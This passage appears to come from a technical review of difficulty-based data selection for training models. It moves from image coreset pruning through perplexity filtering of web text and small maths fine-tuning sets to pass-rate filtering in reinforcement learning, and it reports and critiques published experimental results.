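Liu and Han also set eight time budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, and let each method use its best combination of subset size and epochs. In all 16 comparisons, the winner was a random subset, repeated random sampling or shorter training on the full set. These strategies still won when herding's scoring time was set to zero, so scoring time alone doesn't explain why herding lost. Some wins were narrow. On CIFAR-10, the smallest margin over a selection method was 0.2 points, and when they resampled their three runs, selection methods won 12 of 216 comparisons.

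This is strong evidence against using these methods to speed up a single training run. It leaves open whether dropping both ends of the difficulty range helps, because Liu and Han didn't test CCS or Choi and colleagues' windows. *Moderate Coreset* drops both ends, but its band is fixed, and it had already done worse than random selection on CIFAR-10.

The time spent scoring examples matters less when someone reuses the subset for many training runs. With 10% of Tiny ImageNet, herding beat a random subset by 3.9 points but took 2.65 times as long, including selection. A random subset of about 14% would have matched its accuracy, and the time spent on herding would have been enough to train on a random 30%. Over many runs, the selection time per run becomes small, so herding gains the 3.9 points over a random subset of the same size with almost no extra time. Tuning a window or cutoff takes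 further compute. Training a network at each of ten cutoffs, with the fixed number of updates that Zheng and colleagues used, would take as much compute as ten runs on the full set.

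## Does the pattern hold for language-model text?

On images with their published labels, pruning rarely beat training on the full dataset. In a 2023 experiment on web text, keeping the middle of the difficulty range did beat it, by about 1%. Later studies of web text have mostly favoured scores that don't measure difficulty. For fine-tuning on worked maths solutions, a thousand chosen examples do not beat tens of thousands when the models are compared on equal terms, despite a claim that they do.

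### Easy and hard text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so its training text needs no human labels. The usual difficulty score is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2. The average is 2 ln 2, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

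Text with very low perplexity is often boilerplate, such as cookie notices, or the same phrase repeated many times. Text with very high perplexity is often garbled, but it may also be a specialised page on organic chemistry or text in a language the model rarely saw. Perplexity can't separate these cases, just as EL2N couldn't separate the mislabelled dog from the hairless cat.

Low perplexity scores can also be misleading. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined crawler tarpits, websites that trap data-collecting programs in endless machine-made pages. In one collection of these pages, 68.1% passed a perplexity filter with their HTML tags included, because tags are highly predictable, but only 1.2% passed after the tags were removed.

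### Which band of web text trains the best model?

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, ran the text version of the sliding-window test:

1. Take 7.6 billion tokens from a May 2022 snapshot of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. Rule-based filters had already removed repetitive documents, pages full of special characters, and explicit or toxic text.
2. Join the documents, cut them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and score each sequence with a separate, already trained "reference" model.
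3. Keep the lowest, middle or highest band of scores, at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the data. The middle 30%, for example, runs from the 35th to the 65th percentile.
4. Train a new model with 124 million weights on the band, for 8,000 updates whatever its size.
5. Measure the new model's perplexity on another 266 million tokens from the same snapshot, filtered in the same way.

The best results came from the middle bands, with a 52-billion-parameter model as the reference. Training on the middle 50% lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with the full set, and the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Both did better than the middle 70%. A random subset did worse than the middle band at every size.

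The easiest band did worst, and it did even worse when a larger reference model selected it. This differs from CIFAR-10, where the hardest images made the worst small training sets. The rule-based filters may explain the difference, because they had probably removed much of the garbled text that would otherwise have filled the hardest band.

Marion and colleagues tried two other scores, EL2N and memorisation. For EL2N, they averaged the length of the error vector over all the tokens in a sequence. For memorisation, they gave a reference model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced exactly, which is a different measure from Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score. A high score here means the text is easy for the model.

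The best EL2N subset was again the middle 50%, and the best memorisation subset was the least memorised 70%. Neither beat training on the full set, and selecting by either score did about as well as selecting at random. With half the data kept, the perplexity band was 1.33% better than the best EL2N subset and 1.77% better than the best memorisation subset.

The results depended heavily on the reference model. The best subset chosen using the 52-billion-weight model gave 2.2% lower perplexity than the best one chosen using a 124-million-weight model. Combined with the 0.97% gain, this implies that pruning with the small reference model did about 1.3% worse than using all the data. Cleaner reference data also helped, as the best middle band chosen using a small model trained on Wikipedia beat the best one chosen using a small model trained on CommonCrawl by 0.69%. A reference model 14% of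 the way through training hardly distinguished the bands, while one 55% of the way through worked about as well as a fully trained one.

### How much is a 1% gain worth?

A 0.97% fall in perplexity is a small improvement, equal to a fall of about 0.01 in the average loss per token. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model over a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Scoring 7.6 billion tokens with 52 billion weights therefore takes roughly 30 times as much computation as training the small model. The method makes sense only if someone reuses the scores to train many models or much larger ones.

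Models trained on smaller subsets also made more passes over their data. The 124-million-weight models went through the full set about 4.4 times, the middle half about 9 times and the middle 30% about 15 times. The extra passes may account for part of the gain over the full set.

Marion and colleagues repeated the test with models of 1.5 billion weights. They describe the training as a single pass over the full set, but their stated batch size and number of updates would make two passes. The middle band beat the full set by up to 1.5%. Randomly chosen subsets also sometimes beat the full set, though random selection shouldn't improve the quality of the text, so some of the 1.5% is probably due to chance or to the training settings. The middle band still beat the random subset at every size.

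The test text came from the same snapshot as the training text, which makes the result more surprising but less useful. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that if training were perfect, the best way to predict "dirty" text would always be to train on the same kind of dirty text. Cleaner data can therefore improve results on such a test only because it is easier to learn from in practice. By this argument, the middle band helped because the models were small and trained briefly, and the gain might shrink with better training.

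A test on web text also doesn't show whether the model becomes more useful, so Marion and colleagues fine-tuned their models on six language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. On four of the tasks, the model trained on the middle half of the data by perplexity beat the model trained on all of it, by at most 0.9 points. Each task has two possible answers, and the full-data model scored 49.7% and 51.6% on two of the tasks, no better than guessing, so the models were too weak for the results to be very informative.

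### Filters that rank quality instead of difficulty

People who build large training sets usually have more web text than they have the compute to train on. They can fill the whole training run with text the model hasn't seen before, whether or not they filter it. The unfiltered baseline is then a random subset of the same size as the filtered set, so a filter that beats a random subset also beats training on unfiltered data.

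*ICLHerd* (2026) notes that methods based on loss or perplexity still differ on which part of the difficulty range to keep. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes perplexity filtering as removing outliers, while the version that *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) uses for comparison keeps the documents with the lowest perplexity, the band that did worst for Marion's team.

In *DataMan* (2025), perplexity filtering did worse than random sampling. If the filter kept low-perplexity text, as is common, this agrees with Marion's result and leaves the middle band untested. Selecting documents by rated text quality did much better, and those with the highest overall rating beat even a random sample with 50% more data. *DataMan* also found that lower perplexity doesn't always come with better task scores, which is another reason not to rely on test perplexity alone.

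The most widely used learned filter is a classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues call this type the most effective in practice and describe perplexity as an older method. The classifier learns to tell a small, trusted collection, such as a set of good answers to questions, from ordinary web text. Each web document then gets a score

score = r / (1 + r), where r = (probability of the document in the trusted set) / (probability of the document on the web)

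This formula holds for an ideal classifier. Suppose, in invented units, that document A has a probability of 4 in the trusted set and 8 on the web, while document B has 1 and 0.1. Document A is more typical of the trusted set, but it scores only 0.33, while B scores 0.91. The classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles the trusted set and is unusual on the web.

The score is related to difficulty but depends on two models. Text scores high when its perplexity is high under a model of the web and low under a model of the trusted set. Boilerplate fails because its perplexity is low under the web model, and garbled text fails because its perplexity is high under the trusted-set model. A technical article can pass, although a single web-trained model might give it the same perplexity as the garbled text. So the filter can remove much of the text at both ends of a perplexity ranking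 without discarding everything that is hard.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on text chosen this way, using enough text that none was repeated. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. When the trusted set was a collection of web pages about mathematics, accuracy fell again once the filter was too strict, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

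Strict filtering also hurt the models in a way that didn't show up on the science questions. With most trusted sets, the models' loss on the trusted set first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. In two cases it was higher than for a model trained on unfiltered web text. The loss rose mostly on the trusted documents that looked most like ordinary web pages, because the filter had removed similar text from the training data. This is the coverage problem again, and it appears only when the test includes the kind of text that the filter removed.

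*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested whether filtering CommonCrawl lowers a model's loss. It tried single rules, such as removing repetition or non-English text, and the full pipeline of a well-known filtered dataset. It concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient", which suggests that the low-quality text in an ordinary web crawl does limited harm. If so, there is a limit to how much any filter can lower the loss, including one that drops the hardest text.

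### Do a thousand worked solutions beat 59,000?

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions to maths problems, each with a long chain of reasoning. Two papers from early 2025 reported that about a thousand chosen solutions were enough. Both started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested the fine-tuned model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

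Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model, Gemini, write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew 1,000 questions spread over 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. They compared this set with others from the same collection:

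| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH (easier competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 spread over subjects only | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| 1,000 chosen by all the criteria | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

The model trained on the chosen thousand examples clearly beat the one trained on the random thousand on AIME. It roughly matched the model trained on the full set, which solved one more problem. The 95% interval for the difference between these last two runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 in favour of the full set. Training took 7 GPU hours on the small set and 394 on the full set.

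The better-known AIME score for the small set, 56.7%, comes from a test in which Muennighoff and colleagues made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model trained on all 59,000 solutions scored 53.3% without this help. Dohmatob and colleagues put the two scores side by side in a table of results from several papers. This comparison makes the small set look better than it is.

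The other paper is *LIMO* ("less is more") by Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025). They chose 817 problems from tens of millions and selected solutions for clear structure and frequent checking. Fine-tuning on this set raised the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning the same starting model on two much larger sets gave 50.2% with 114,000 examples and 6.5% with 100,000.

These sets differ in much more than size. The 114,000 examples cover science, coding and puzzles as well as maths, and their solutions were written by DeepSeek-R1, a model known for long chains of reasoning. The 100,000 are maths problems with step-by-step solutions that nobody selected for quality, and fine-tuning on them made the starting model worse. Neither set contains the LIMO examples, and there was no comparison with 817 random examples from the same source. The results show that 817 good solutions beat 100,000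 poor ones, but not that adding more good solutions would hurt.

Ye and colleagues did isolate some of the causes:

- **Quality of the solutions.** They took 500 problems and sorted the available solutions into five levels of quality. Training on the best solutions gave about 15 points more on AIME than training on the worst ones to the same problems.
- **Difficulty of the problems.** They compared three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Past AIME problems, the hardest set, gave 51.5% on AIME, a gain of 16 points from the change of problems alone. They also gave the best result on the easier MATH test, so the gain wasn't only from practising on the same kind of exam.
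- **The starting model.** Fine-tuning Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size that had seen less mathematics, on the same 817 examples gave only 10.0% on AIME.

The last result fits Ye and colleagues' own explanation, that a few examples can only bring out reasoning ability the model already gained in pretraining.

Correct answers seem to matter less than the experiments with wrong labels would suggest. A grader model judged only 53.6% of the chosen s1 solutions to be correct, yet training on them still worked. An example teaches an image classifier only its label, whereas a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains many valid steps and shows how to check one's work. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar result, in which solutions reworded by a language model, some with errors,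 could be better training data than handwritten ones.

### What happens with more data

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, varied the number of examples directly. They trained the same Qwen2.5 starting model on long DeepSeek-R1 solutions from a mixture of mathematical subjects, after removing solutions with wrong answers. They also tested public models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B on larger sets, and the last three rows of the table show those results. They divided the AIME problems into four groups by difficulty, with 12 problems in the "hard" group.

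| Training examples | Hard problems | All 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 49.0% | 63.8% |
| 114,000 (public model) | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| 800,000 (public model) | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| 1 million (public model) | 64.6% | 71.7% |

More data improved the average score as well as results on the hard problems. The LIMO and s1 models, tested in the same way, averaged 53.8% and 35.8%, and an improved version of s1 averaged 56.3%. None of them beat the score Sun and colleagues got from 1,000 solutions chosen only for their length and a spread of subjects. The s1 paper reported a higher score for its model, perhaps partly because it tested each problem once instead of averaging eight attempts.

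Comparisons between teams are unreliable here too. Ye's team got 50.2% from the set of 114,000 examples, but the public model trained on a set of that size scored 64.2% in Sun's tests. That 14-point gap is twice LIMO's reported advantage over the same data.

Most of the gain on hard problems comes before 10,000 examples. After that, accuracy stays near 50% until the last row, where the data differ in source as well as size. The hard group is small, so one problem moves the score by 8.3 points. Sun and colleagues also defined the groups partly by how well models fine-tuned on small sets had done. They counted a problem as medium if such a model solved it more than half the time, so the hard group was bound to contain problems that these models had failed.

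Choosing examples carefully helped less than adding more. Sun and colleagues picked about 1,000 examples for their similarity to the hard test problems, which nobody could do in practice. This raised accuracy on those problems from 28.4% to 33.6%, while doubling an ordinary set from 1,000 to 2,000 examples raised accuracy to 38.5%. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), which used a broader range of reasoning tasks, results were still improving at 500,000 examples, whether the examples were selected at random or for variety of reasoning strategy.

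Sun and colleagues explain the difference between medium and hard problems by the number of steps. Medium problems need a few steps, and the model can solve most of them once it has learnt to write long solutions and check them. About 500 examples from any branch of mathematics are enough to teach this. Hard problems need many steps in a row, and the chance of getting them all right is roughly the product of the chances for each. With ten steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time solves 35% of problems, and a model with 96% accuracy per step solves 66%. The researchers split one AIME problem into four parts, on which the LIMO model's success rates were 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25%. The product of these rates is 19%, and the model solved the whole problem in 12.5% of attempts.

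### Does the theory of labellers and pruners explain this?

After the papers appeared, Dohmatob and colleagues offered their linear theory as an explanation of these results. In that theory, hard examples are best when the labels are good. The researchers treat the starting model as the labeller. They argue that it is a strong labeller for AIME as a whole, so a small set of hard examples is best, but a weak one for the hardest problems, so more data is better.

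The figures don't support the first half of this claim. When the s1 experiment's large and small sets were compared on equal terms, the large one did as well or slightly better. In Sun's experiments, the average score rose with more data, mostly because of gains on the hard problems. Between 1,000 and 1 million examples, the average rose by 16 points, and about 14.5 of those came from the 12 hard problems. The easy and medium problems added little because the model already solved more than 90% of them after training on 1,000 examples.

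The starting model is also a poor match for the theory's labeller, which supplies the training labels. Here Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and people wrote most of the solutions. Sun and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.1% on the hard problems, while the starting model scored 1.0%. The starting model was not strong on average either, solving only about 15% of the AIME problems. If the labeller is whoever wrote the solutions, it was fairly good on both groups, and the theory gives no reason for the best choice of data to differ between them.

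The theory might still be right about the case it covers, in which the labeller and pruner are fixed and the model learns a boundary from scratch. Fine-tuning a model that already knows most of the mathematics is a different case. Sun's account is that a few hundred examples teach a way of working and further examples make it more reliable. This account needs fewer assumptions and fits both groups of problems.

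### Were the hardest problems worth dropping?

Neither LIMO nor s1 tested this. Both dropped problems as too easy if a model could already solve them, and neither set an upper limit on difficulty. LIMO kept problems that even the strongest models it tried often failed, as long as a correct solution was available. Its comparison of three difficulty levels found no point at which harder problems became worse training data, but the hardest level was still an exam for school students.

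Difficulty is also hard to separate from length, because harder problems have longer solutions. Yu and colleagues cite work finding that solution length matters more than problem difficulty. Another study they cite found that accuracy rises with length and then falls, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. A preference for hard problems may therefore be partly a preference for long solutions, up to a point.

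Some newer fine-tuning methods in the survey drop the hardest examples and focus on problems that are moderately difficult for the model at its current stage. Others give more weight to easy examples, to keep the model from forgetting what it knew, or to hard examples, to teach it something new.

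## Why drop problems a model always or never solves in reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning can train a language model on worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong, for instance by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers often drop problems that the model always or never solves. This removes both the easiest and the hardest problems, as in the image experiments, but the reason for removing the hardest ones is different.

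### Why both extremes teach nothing

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. A right attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each attempt then receives

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the update changes the attempt's probability in proportion to this number. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Groups of eight give these advantages:

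| Right attempts | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If the model's true pass rate on a problem is p and it makes G attempts, the chance that all of them score the same is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table gives this chance and the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), which measures how much the attempts tend to differ.

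| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Chance of no update, 8 attempts | Chance of no update, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% |

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, connect the variance to how much a model can still learn from a problem. They assume a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. They then calculate how far the best possible model under that penalty lies from the starting one:

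distance = log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β ≈ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The distance is zero at pass rates of 0 and 1. It is zero at 0 because the best model only reweights answers the starting model already gives, and none of those is right.

Bae and colleagues present the right-hand side as a lower bound that peaks at a pass rate of 0.5, but it is only an approximation for large β. The exact distance peaks at a pass rate of 0.42 when β = 1 and 0.10 when β = 0.1. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of many reasoning models removed this penalty. The theory therefore gives a good reason to drop the extremes but a weak reason to centre the band on 0.5.

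The size of an update also depends on how the algorithm scales its advantages. *ExpThink* (2026) divides them by the number of correct attempts instead of the standard deviation used in GRPO, which makes updates larger for harder problems that the model sometimes solves.

### Filtering while the model trains

A pass-rate filter might save computation, remove problems with wrong answer keys, or improve results on problems outside the training set, but each of these benefits needs its own evidence.

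Bae and colleagues measured computation and results on new problems. Their algorithm fills each training batch as follows:

1. Take one of the problems that the run has visited least, and have the current model attempt it 16 times.
2. Keep the problem and its attempts if the share of right answers lies between two thresholds. Otherwise discard them.
3. Repeat until the batch holds 16 problems, then update the model once.

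The experiments trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and tested it on five sets of maths problems. On one set, AIME, a single extra right answer raises the five-set average by 0.67 points, so the last column leaves AIME out.

| Pass rates kept | Average, five sets | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| All except 0 | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| All except 1 | 24.2% | 29.5% |
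| All except 0 and 1 | 27.3% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% | 32.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% | 35.9% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% | 35.7% |

Training only on problems with solve rates in a band centred on 0.5 beat unfiltered training, and the gain from the narrower bands doesn't depend on AIME. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 band scored 41.8%, compared with 39.6% for unfiltered training.

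All six filters that cut only one end did worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues explain this by saying that training needs a balance between rewarding good attempts and penalising bad ones. That can't easily explain why dropping only the never-solved problems lowered the score by 1.4 points, since those problems should have contributed nothing. Chance may account for some of the drop. Their reward also gave points for format and for keeping to one language, so the model could still learn something from a group of wrong answers.

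The filtered runs also trained on more useful problems. Every run made the same number of updates, but a filtered run discarded unsuitable attempts and generated more until its batch held 16 useful problems. Some problems in an unfiltered batch contributed nothing. Filtering still helped when Bae and colleagues compared runs by elapsed time, which includes the time spent on the extra attempts.

The narrowest band exceeded the unfiltered run's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but it needed so many extra attempts that training took longer overall. A narrow band wastes attempts because it rejects many suitable problems by chance. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, the measured rate falls outside the 0.4 to 0.6 band 45% of the time.

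This kind of filter can't identify useless attempts until the model has generated them, so it saves only the computation of the update.

### Using a problem's history

Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, avoid most of this waste by predicting which problems will suit the model. Their method, CDAS, gives each problem a difficulty D and the model a competence C, which is minus the average difficulty. Each time the model attempts a problem, the method compares the result with what it expected:

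surprise = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C)) − measured pass rate

A problem's difficulty, D, is the average of all its surprises so far. Suppose the model's competence, C, stays at 0 and a new problem starts at D = 0, so the expected pass rate is 0.5. If the model solves the problem in 2 of 8 attempts, the surprise is 0.25 and D rises to 0.25. The expected pass rate is then 0.44. If the model solves it in 3 of the next 8 attempts, the surprise is 0.06 and D falls to about 0.16. Each batch takes half its problems from just above the model's competence and half from just below.

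The history helps because eight attempts give only a noisy measurement of how often the model solves a problem. Kong and colleagues picked two problems that the model had solved in every attempt at its last visit. The first had taken 25 visits to reach that point, and the second had taken six. In 32 new attempts at each, the model solved the first problem 69% of the time and the second every time. A model that solves a problem 69% of the time will get it right in all eight attempts about 5% of the time.

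They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH dataset and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Selection method | After 55 updates | After 110 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.20% | 44.09% |
| More weight on problems with low pass rates | 44.06% | 44.66% |
| Dropping pass rates of 0 and 1 | 43.99% | 45.52% |
| CDAS | 44.51% | 45.89% |

Dropping the two extremes gained 1.4 points over random selection, and CDAS gained 1.8. Dropping the extremes by generating and discarding attempts took 2.33 times as long as CDAS. On competitive programming problems, both methods scored about 3 points above random selection.

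CDAS beats dropping the extremes by only 0.4 points, which fits the earlier result from *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* that measuring pass rates better hardly changed final accuracy.

### Filters applied before training

Many developers filter once, before training starts. According to Lambert, a common rule is to have the starting model attempt each problem several times, for example 16, and keep the problems it solves 20% to 80% of the time. The developers of ByteDance's Seed-Thinking 1.5, Phi-4 and Skywork OR-1 used forms of this rule. The rule is stricter than the zero-advantage argument justifies, because a problem with a 5% pass rate still produces an update in more than half of all groups of 16 attempts.

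Filters from 2026 use tests that need less compute or add a second model. *LongZero* (2026), which trains models to reason over long texts, has the model answer its own questions in small batches of attempts. It keeps a question once the model has given one right and one wrong answer, which takes three attempts on average at a pass rate of 0.5. This filter kept 13.1% of one model's questions and 17.7% of another's.

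*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes keeping most questions only if their pass rate falls within a set range, but it uses a different rule for web-search questions, where attempts are expensive. A strong model answers each of these 32 times from memory, and the filter keeps the ones it gets right less than 30% of the time. This removes questions that don't need a search, but not questions that nobody can answer.

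In Bae and colleagues' experiments, filtering problems during training worked better than using a fixed filter. Keeping only problems that the starting model solved 20% to 80% of the time gave 26.3%, the same as no filter. Using a stronger model's pass rates instead gave 28.4%, and applying the same 20% to 80% range during training gave 29.8%. The stronger model's pass rates probably worked better than the starting model's because they fell between the trained model's pass rates before and after training.

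Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used a weak and a strong model, each making 16 attempts. They dropped a problem if any of these was true:

- The weak model solved it at least 15 times, so it was too easy.
- The strong model never solved it, which often meant that the problem was ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or was unsuitable for training.
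- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one, which they traced in many cases to a wrong answer key that the weak model had probably memorised.

They also dropped many maths problems that were easy for the strong model and science problems on which the two models differed little. Together the rules cut the collection from about 210,000 problems to 92,000.

To test the effect on results, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 updates on either all the maths problems or the filtered ones, which were mostly harder:

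| Test | All maths problems | Filtered maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| AMC (school competition) | 52.1% | 58.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval (short coding tasks) | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder coding tasks) | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| MultiHiertt (harder table questions) | 32.0% | 35.5% |

The filter improved results on new maths problems, especially hard ones, but made the model worse at easy coding tasks, a decline that tests on maths alone would have missed. Cheng and colleagues saw accuracy on these tasks collapse partway through training.

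### Wrong answer keys

Cheng and colleagues' filter removed easy problems as well as problems with bad answer keys, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the gain came from removing the bad keys. *LongZero* also reports defects among the questions its model always failed, such as two documents that gave conflicting values for the same thing, but it did not test the effect of removing only those questions.

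In theory, a wrong answer key does no harm if the model's attempts are never marked correct. If the answer is 21 but the key says 12, a model that answers 21 every time scores zero on every attempt and doesn't change. But if one attempt in eight gives 12 by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the update teaches the model the mistake. Dropping problems with a pass rate of zero therefore removes wrong keys mostly before they do harm. Requiring a pass rate of at least 20% also removes wrong keys that match a rare mistake. Neither filter removes wrong keys that match a common mistake.

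The same minimum also removes correct problems that the model has only just begun to solve. One success in eight could mean that the model has found the right method or that it has made the same mistake as the answer key. Comparing two models doesn't reliably separate these cases either. If a weak and a strong model each solve a problem half the time, the weak one will score higher over 16 attempts each about 43% of the time by chance, and Cheng and colleagues' third rule would then drop a sound problem.

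### Hard problems that become solvable

A problem's pass rate depends on the model and can change as the model trains. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school maths problems while a small Qwen2.5 model trained on them. The model's average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that began with medium pass rates, between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 21% were still in that range at the end, and 65% of the problems in the range by then had started outside it. The overall ranking of the problems changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last rankings. A fixed list of medium problems therefore goes out of date, even though the hardest problems mostly remain the hardest.

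Li and colleagues then compared ways of choosing problems, with three training runs for each. They defined the bands by the current model's pass rate over eight attempts.

| Problems used | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| All | 64.44% |
| All, ordered once from easy to hard | 65.22% |
| Always the medium band (3 to 5 right) | 64.49% |
| Bands of rising difficulty, up to 2 to 4 right | 65.91% |
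| The same, then 100 more updates at 1 to 3 right | 64.05% |

Training only on problems in the medium band was no better than training on all of them, although Bae and colleagues had gained nearly 4 points from a similar band. One likely reason is that they refilled each batch, whereas here problems outside the band seem to have been dropped from the update and not replaced. Late in training, only about a tenth of problems were in the medium band, so a batch of eight would often contain just one of them.

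Moving to harder problems beat the fixed band in all three runs, but moving too far erased the gain. The differences are small. In two of the runs, the rising bands beat the simple easy-to-hard order by less than 0.4 points.

Dropping every problem with a pass rate of zero can also discard much of the data. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model attempted 17,000 maths problems 32 times each and solved fewer than half of them even once. Some problems that look unsolvable only need more attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts of a typical filter, but an 80% chance of solving the problem at least once in 20 visits of eight attempts each.

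Continued training alone makes few of the hard problems solvable, though. When Qu and colleagues trained the model only on hard problems, about 6% became solvable. Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over, sped up progress at first but left fewer hard problems solvable in the end. Training kept improving the model on problems where it already earned rewards. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same split, in which easy questions soon stop producing useful updates and progress on hard ones depends on the model happening to find a right answer.

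Qu and colleagues' remedy is to put the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt. The model continues from there, so some of its attempts succeed and the group's rewards differ. Training mixes these prompts with the original ones, and the skill carries over to problems without the hint. On the hard training set, this made 10% more problems solvable than standard reinforcement learning did. The trained model scored up to 58% on AIME 2025, compared with 48% for the starting model, but that gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

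Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, combine hints with a filter. They drop problems that a weak model finds easy and problems that the model being trained never solves. A stronger model then splits each remaining solution into steps and scores their importance. Problems with the lowest pass rates get the most hints, which are withdrawn one at a time during training, least important first. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose by 5.8 to 9.3 points over three starting models. This gain again combines the effects of the training, the filter and the hints.

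*DARE* (2026) also treats filtering alone as too limited, and adapts the training signal as well as the choice of problems to their difficulty.

### Why this differs from pruning labelled data

A classifier learns from the correct label even when its prediction is far off, so a hard example has a large gradient. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the differences between its own attempts. The table compares the two settings, using the three cat pictures from the earlier explanation of EL2N and reinforcement learning problems with the same chances of a right answer.

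| Chance of the right answer | EL2N with a label | Reward variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.0099 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.0099 |

Dropping the easiest examples removes little influence on training in both supervised and reinforcement learning. But the hardest labelled pictures have large gradients, whereas a problem the model never solves has no influence on training, at least until the model improves.

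Hints work because they restore some of the information a label would have supplied. Worked solutions supply more, so a fine-tuning set like LIMO can include very hard problems.
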